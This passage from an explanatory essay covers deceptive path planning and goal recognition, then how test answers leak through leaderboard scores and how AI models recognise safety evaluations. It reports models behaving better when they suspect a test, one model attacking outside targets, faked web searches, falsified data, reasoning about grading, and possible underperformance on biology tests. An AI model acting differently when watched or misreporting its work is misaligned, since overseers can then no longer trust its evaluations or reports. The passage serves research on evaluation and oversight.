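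Liu and colleagues also showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a path, people guessed little better than chance, even when the agent was honest. They were less accurate overall than the algorithm, and the warning made them suspect honest agents too. Agents hid their goal better when there were five possible goals than when there were three. With three goals and three quarters of the path visible, people guessed the ambiguous agent's goal at least as accurately as the honest agent's. Participants had little incentive to try hard, so the study is weak evidence of how a determined observer would do.

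The ambiguity policy also depends on good estimates of each action's value. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found the policy ineffective when the agent had to learn these estimates without a model of its environment, because the agent explored the wrong places. Their replacement, which behaves deceptively while it is still learning, did about as well as the original policy does with a model.

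### Changing the streets

A designer who controls the setting can also change how long a goal stays hidden. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure of this, worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take before its goal becomes clear. On Iris's grid it is 4, because the shortest routes to both buildings can share up to 4 blocks north.

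They aim to make goals easier to recognize without lengthening anyone's shortest route. In their example, passengers in an airport walk to domestic or international gates, and a single barrier reduces the measure from 4 to 0. Closing the street directly north of the station would also reduce it to 0 in Iris's case. She could still reach the clinic in six blocks, but she would have to start west, and someone going to the library would have to start east.

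The measure assumes that people take the shortest route, but Iris doesn't have to. With the street closed, she could walk one block east, four north and three west, eight blocks in total. After her first block, the observer would give the library a probability of 88%, compared with 81% if the street were open, because the shortest walk to the library now has to start east. Masters and Sardina point out that the closure makes an honest walker's goal easier to infer but also lets a deceptive walker mislead the observer sooner.

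Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, drop the assumption that people act efficiently. They train a neural network to predict the measure from a layout and a model of how people behave, then use it to search for better layouts. In experiments with people, the new layouts made goals easier to recognize. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes a version with the opposite aim, which changes the setting to keep goals private.

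### Language models as observers

The observers so far were special-purpose algorithms or people. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models a formal description of a task, a list of possible goals and some of an agent's actions, and asked them to score each goal. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal received the highest score, even if other goals tied with it, so a model could improve its accuracy by giving many goals the top score. Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals with the top score.

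| Observer | Accuracy, 10% → 100% of actions seen | Precision, 10% → 100% of actions seen |
|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose algorithm | 44.8% → 98.8% | 39.4% → 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% → 96.9% | 27.6% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% → 78.5% | 14.9% → 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% → 44.8% | 16.4% → 32.1% |

GPT-4o was no more accurate with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Relying on this weakness would be risky, because GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, nearly matched the special-purpose algorithm when given all the actions. The prompt may also have reduced the models' accuracy, because it required scores before any explanation and did not mention that some actions were missing.

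The agents in this experiment were not trying to hide anything, so it does not show how well a language model would do against someone like Iris. A model trained on text about deception might flag a detour that fools a cost model as possible deception. It might also flag honest people's actions this way, as the volunteers did.

### Being watched again and again

Iris's route north hides her destination on a single trip, but it can reveal it if she repeats the route. Suppose that she takes it on every trip to the clinic, but picks at random among the 15 shortest routes when she goes to the library. Only one of those 15 begins with four blocks north. After those four blocks, an observer that has learned her habits would therefore assign the clinic a probability of 94%, 15 times that of the library. She can prevent this by also walking north first when she goes to the library.

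In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested concealment over 400 trips on grids with five possible goals. The observer, a small neural network, predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each path. It then received the true goal and the whole path. Fixed strategies, including the ambiguity policy of Liu and colleagues, concealed the goal fairly well at first but became less effective as the observer learned.

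A planner that adjusted its route after every trip also fell behind the observer, because each adjustment responded to an earlier, weaker version of it. The researchers' method also adjusts the planner's starting point every two trips, using a calculation that accounts for how the observer learns. Throughout the trips, the observer assigned the true goal the lowest probability under this method, though the paths were slightly longer. In a harder version, pirates chased the agent toward whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught the agent more often as the observer gained experience, whichever method the agent used, but the rate rose more slowly with the new method.

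The observer learned the true goal after every trip, and the planner learned what the observer had guessed. Both might lack this feedback in practice, and a person hiding from a commercial AI system would rarely find out the system's guesses. If the goal is the same on every trip, the observer can combine weak clues from different trips.

### What actions cannot settle

A person's actions leave some uncertainty about their goal even if they aren't trying to hide it. Inferring a reward function from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many reward functions explain the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) reports that inverse reinforcement learning methods also have trouble with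 deceptive examples.

If people can make mistakes, choosing the simplest explanation of their actions is not enough to identify their goals, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018. Iris may walk to the clinic because she wants to go there and navigates well. Or she may want to avoid the clinic but always do the opposite of what would help, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same walk, and the strange ones are about as simple as the sensible one. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people pursue goals. Ramírez and Geffner, for example, assume that people prefer efficient plans.

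This ambiguity helps conceal Iris's reasons and what she would do elsewhere, but not her destination, because she arrives at the clinic under all three explanations.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far an observer can predict choices in a new setting. They are concerned with predicting AI agents, but the mathematics also fits a person who knows the effects of their choices in familiar settings and always picks what they believe is best. Suppose that an AI system has watched a doctor choose between drugs A and B. It wants to predict her choice for patients whose blood pressure another treatment has fixed at a normal level. If it knows nothing else about them, it can rule out B only if

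P(normal pressure and A works) > P(normal pressure and B works) + P(pressure not normal),

where the probabilities on each side come from patients who took that drug in the familiar setting. The left side is the lowest success rate that the doctor could expect from A, and the right side is the highest she could expect from B. The gap between them arises because the data do not show how patients with abnormal pressure would have responded if it had been normal, so she might believe almost anything about them.

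Suppose that A works for 95% of patients with normal pressure and B for 20%. If 90% of patients have normal pressure, A works for at least 85.5% of all patients and B for at most 28%, so the observer can be sure that she won't choose B. If only 40% have normal pressure, A works for at least 38% and B for at most 68%, so she might choose either drug. If she knows that blood pressure will behave differently but not how, the observer can't rule out anything. Watching her in several different settings can narrow the possibilities, so people have less of this protection when an AI system follows them from work to shops to home than when it sees them in only one place.

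### When the observer is there to help

An assistant often needs to know a goal that a person would hide from another observer. Suppose Iris walks one block a minute, and an assistant needs three minutes to arrange a wheelchair at her destination. If she walks west first, the assistant is 97% sure after two minutes that she is going to the clinic, and it has four minutes left to arrange the wheelchair. If she walks north first, the assistant still has to guess when three minutes remain, and it will send the wheelchair to the wrong building half the time.

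For cooperative observers, Kulkarni and colleagues reverse their method and look for plans whose observations fit as few goals as possible. Their cooking robot does this by asking the person to pass the sugar. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) combines the two aims in plans that reveal a goal to a friendly observer and hide it from a hostile one. This requires the two observers to receive different observations. For example, Iris could share her location with the assistant while the cameras still can't distinguish east from west.

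Iris loses that option if the system she wants help from is also the one she wants to hide her destination from. She could ask it to arrange a wheelchair at both buildings, which would keep her destination private but leave one wheelchair unused.

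## Hiding test answers and whether a situation is a test

Like Iris, the people who test an AI system may want to hide the answers from it and, in a safety test, the fact that it is being tested.

### How scores give away the answers

An operator who never publishes a test's answers still leaks them by publishing scores, because every score depends on all the answers. Suppose that a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and the operator reports the score of every submission. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can do the following:

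1. Submit 400 sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. Reverse every answer in the sets that score below 50%, which puts them above 50% too.
4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the sets now give.

Random answers score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. After step 3, the average set gets about 50.4% of the questions right. That is hardly better than tossing a coin, but the advantages add up across the votes. With k submissions and n questions, the majority is right with a probability of about

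Φ(√(2k / πn)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For 400 submissions this is 56.3%, nearly 13 standard deviations above chance.

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version that discards the sets below 50% instead of reversing them, which would score about 54.5% here. Blum and Hardt tried it on a simulated competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted toward the public score. That score improved steadily with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance.

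Rounding the scores to whole percentages would not help. About two thirds of the random sets would show 50%, and the attacker could ignore them. The remaining third are furthest from chance, and a vote among them alone scores about 57%.

Exact scores can reveal every answer. An attacker changes one answer at a time, resubmits and sees whether the score rises or falls, which takes about 10,000 submissions for the whole test. A score is a count of correct answers, so the reconstruction attacks on databases also apply to it.

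Honest developers can cause the same leak. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that developers often use one holdout set repeatedly to adjust a model's settings. If a developer fixed 400 models in advance, there would be a 95% chance that all their scores on 10,000 questions were within 2.2 points of their true accuracy. This guarantee no longer holds when earlier scores influence later models, as they do in the majority vote.

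### Reporting only clear improvements

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits how often participants can submit and uses separate data for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still drift away from the truth. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, gives participants less to learn from:

1. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the holdout set.
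2. If it is lower than the last reported rate by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it.
3. Otherwise, report the old rate again.

A participant whose submission is slightly better, slightly worse or terrible gets the same reply. Since the reported rate can fall by η only about 1/η times, most replies are repeats, and there are relatively few possible sequences of replies. Blum and Hardt count these sequences to show that, after k submissions,

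P(reported rate is off by more than ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1).

Here "off" means different from the true error rate of the best submission so far. This difference grows only with the cube root of log(kn)/n if the margin is well chosen, but can grow with √(k/n) under ordinary scores.

But the guarantee is weak for a test of ordinary size. With 10,000 questions, 400 submissions and a margin of about 5 points, it gives 95% confidence only that the reported rate is within about 16 points of the true rate. Reducing the 16 points to 5 would take roughly 320,000 questions.

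The Ladder does much better against the majority vote than this worst case suggests. Even with no margin, only six or seven of 400 random submissions would set a new record on average, so the attacker would have that many useful votes instead of 400. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the bias stayed within the range that luck alone would produce.

They also reran a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, participants had hardly overfitted to the public scores, so this shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, not that it prevents cheating.

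A participant with several accounts can collect more replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the operator needs about ten times as much data.

### A holdout set that developers can reuse

The Ladder suits competitions, where only the best result matters. A developer who is building a model usually wants to know something else, which is whether its performance on the training data will carry over to new data. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout for this:

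1. The developer chooses something to measure, such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on both the training data and the holdout set.
3. If the two results are close, it reports only that they agree.
4. If they are not, it reports the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a model scores 92% in training and 91% on the holdout set, the developer learns only that the 92% is about right. If the holdout score is 81%, the developer might receive 81.4% and lose one unit of the allowance.

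The proof uses differential privacy, but applies it to individual test questions instead of people's records. No single question can change the replies much, so the developer can't fit a model closely to the particular questions in the set. The number of measurements Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the number of test questions, n, as long as the number that disagree between the training and test sets grows no faster than n².

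A second method, SparseValidate, answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set, such as whether a model's accuracy is at least 90%. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. For one model fixed in advance, the chance that its score on 10,000 questions is off by more than 5 points is below 4 in 10²². Fifty answers allow 2⁵⁰ sequences, each of which could lead the developer to a different model. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance of at most one in two million that the final model's score is off by more than 5 points. After 72 answers, this limit exceeds 100% and no longer provides a guarantee.

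The developer can ask many more questions if most of the answers are predictable. If at most five of 400 questions get an unexpected answer, only about 84 billion histories are possible, which is less than the number possible with 37 unrestricted answers. The chance of a misleading score is then at most one in 30 billion. Occasional checks on a finished model therefore use up little of a test, while a long series of surprises uses it up quickly.

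### Choosing with a detector or training against it

Developers can also make a test for misalignment (goals or behavior they did not intend) less useful by overusing it. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) imagines a developer whose training ideas each have a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. A detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model that fails would pass after a slight change to its weights.

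Suppose the developer trains a model, runs the detector once at the end and, if the model fails, discards it and tries another idea. The odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. Getting a passing model takes between five and six tries on average, so the detector reveals only a handful of pass-or-fail results.

If the developer penalizes the model during training whenever it fails, the detector influences every weight update, and training is likely to find the small change that hides misalignment the detector would otherwise have caught. MacDermott thinks the chance that a passing model is aligned would stay at about 10%, though this depends on the path training takes and does not follow from the assumptions alone.

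He compares the two cases to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence works well, but putting the sentence on a poster does not, because people can look up the translation before they arrive.

Choosing among finished models is safe only if the developer starts over after a failure. If the developer instead keeps modifying one misaligned model, and each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 88%. MacDermott accepts that developers use earlier results to choose what to try next, but argues that in practice this causes much less overfitting than training does.

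The benefit also depends on how many models are aligned and how well the test distinguishes them from misaligned ones. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Using two independent detectors like the one in the original example would raise the chance from 50% to 90%.

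One commenter objected that the training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps trying ideas until one passes would then get an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as with no detector, though a long run of failures would at least be a warning. The reply was that some ideas would probably fail even if alignment is easy, so testing would still be useful.

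*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* questions the sharp division between training and testing. Ordinary training objectives already include many things that correlate with alignment, and some measures may do more good in training than held back for testing. This is compatible with MacDermott's argument as long as the developer keeps at least one good detector out of training, because the developer needs it to measure whether training worked.

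### Measuring whether a model can tell

A newly written test keeps its answers secret, but a model may still recognize it as a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) treated evaluation awareness as a classification problem, in which a model reads a transcript and judges whether it comes from a test or from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this measure and two others on OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

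- **Detection.** A separate copy of the model reads the transcript and classifies it.
- **Stated awareness.** Another model checks whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions that its alignment is under evaluation.
- **Metagaming.** Another model checks whether the reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work.

| Source of the transcripts | Detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
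|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The three measures give very different results on the same tests. When asked, GPT-5.2 could identify the tests for cheating every time, but it mentioned an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of its own attempts. Detection measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, so it may overstate how often the model considers the question unprompted. Stated awareness misses anything the model does not write down.

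A detection rate is also of little use without the false-alarm rate. The detector is about 18 times as likely to return a verdict of "test" for a test as for real use. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, that verdict would raise the probability that a conversation was a test to only about 1.8%. A verdict of "real use" would be much more reliable, because the detector missed almost none of the tests.

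### Why a recognized test may mislead

Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction a of the tasks it believes are tests and a fraction b of the others. If it recognizes a fraction q of the tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of the tasks they believe are real and in none of those they believe are tests. If one recognizes half of the tests, it will misbehave in 1% of them. If the other recognizes 99%, it will misbehave in 0.02%. Yet both will misbehave in nearly 2% of real tasks, provided they usually recognize real use as real. The tester can exclude the tests that the model recognized and recalculate the rate, but only if the recognition left a trace.

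Anthropic found signs of this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model showed that it recognized a test about 13% of the time and generally behaved unusually well afterward. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal representations connected with artificial or suspicious situations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the recognition itself.

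Even when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so that awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic also doubted that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Recognizing a test may simply remind the model of ethical principles. Either way, the test result would poorly predict its ordinary behavior.

Tests can also overstate how dangerous a model is. The UK AI Security Institute gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to be open by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified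 flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. The institute did not dismiss the result, however, because in earlier security incidents other models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations between people and an earlier model, after software had removed identifying details. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to look for misbehavior in it. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

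These replays were about as hard for GPT-5.2 to recognize as the original conversations. The detector classified 5.12% of them as tests, compared with 5.38% for real use, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

The replays also gave useful forecasts, but not always. In 13 cases across several releases, a rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and the replays could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also fixed predictions for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at its behavior after release. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to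 have searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Replaying a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of revealing a disaster that occurs once in 10 million. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it can miss behavior that develops over several turns. However, early experiments with longer replays did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Outside researchers lack access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

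Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on the live ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results of tool calls. At first, a judge that compared a simulated session with the real one mistook the simulation for the original only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

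That result comes from one judge comparing sessions from particular models. An agent in a long task may receive many results that each fit a simulation slightly better than reality. If 100 independent results each multiplied the odds of a test by 1.1, they would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against into about 14 to 1 in favor. A simulator therefore has to be more convincing in each detail as tasks get longer.

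### Newer models

OpenAI used the same method on GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026, replaying 54,218 programming tasks from its employees. The judge mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so part of the difference between those sessions and the replays may reflect how readily each model voices suspicion.

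Astra had 34 serious instances of misbehavior in these replays, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a possible test, Astra had 57% fewer. Test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but this comparison can't rule out awareness they didn't express.

Tests written specifically for evaluation were much easier to recognize. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 50.6% of its attempts at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, compared with 36% of 100 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra recognized half of its runs as tests and behaved perfectly in them, its rate in the others would still be only about 0.34%. However, if Astra also recognized tests without saying so, the results could hide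 a much higher rate of misbehavior. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, given its high awareness of being tested and the short testing period.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar objection to one of OpenAI's results. OpenAI added a forbidden shortcut to some very difficult cybersecurity problems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt to use it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, but it reasoned about its grading in at least half of its runs. OpenAI explains that this reasoning was mostly about whether the problems were deliberately impossible. The objection still has force, because a model that suspects this also suspects that the situation is artificial. However, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about the planted shortcut itself and still tried to use it in most runs, so awareness does not always lead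 to good behavior.

OpenAI wrote some of its other alignment tests after Astra finished training, so the model could not have learned them in advance. But if a model reasons about its grading during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions were in the training data.

The problem appears to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz expects later versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on some biology tests because it detected that it was being evaluated.

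Developers could lower the reported figures by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions a test. But that would be training against a detector, which by MacDermott's reasoning is more likely to produce a model that stops mentioning tests than one that can't recognize them.
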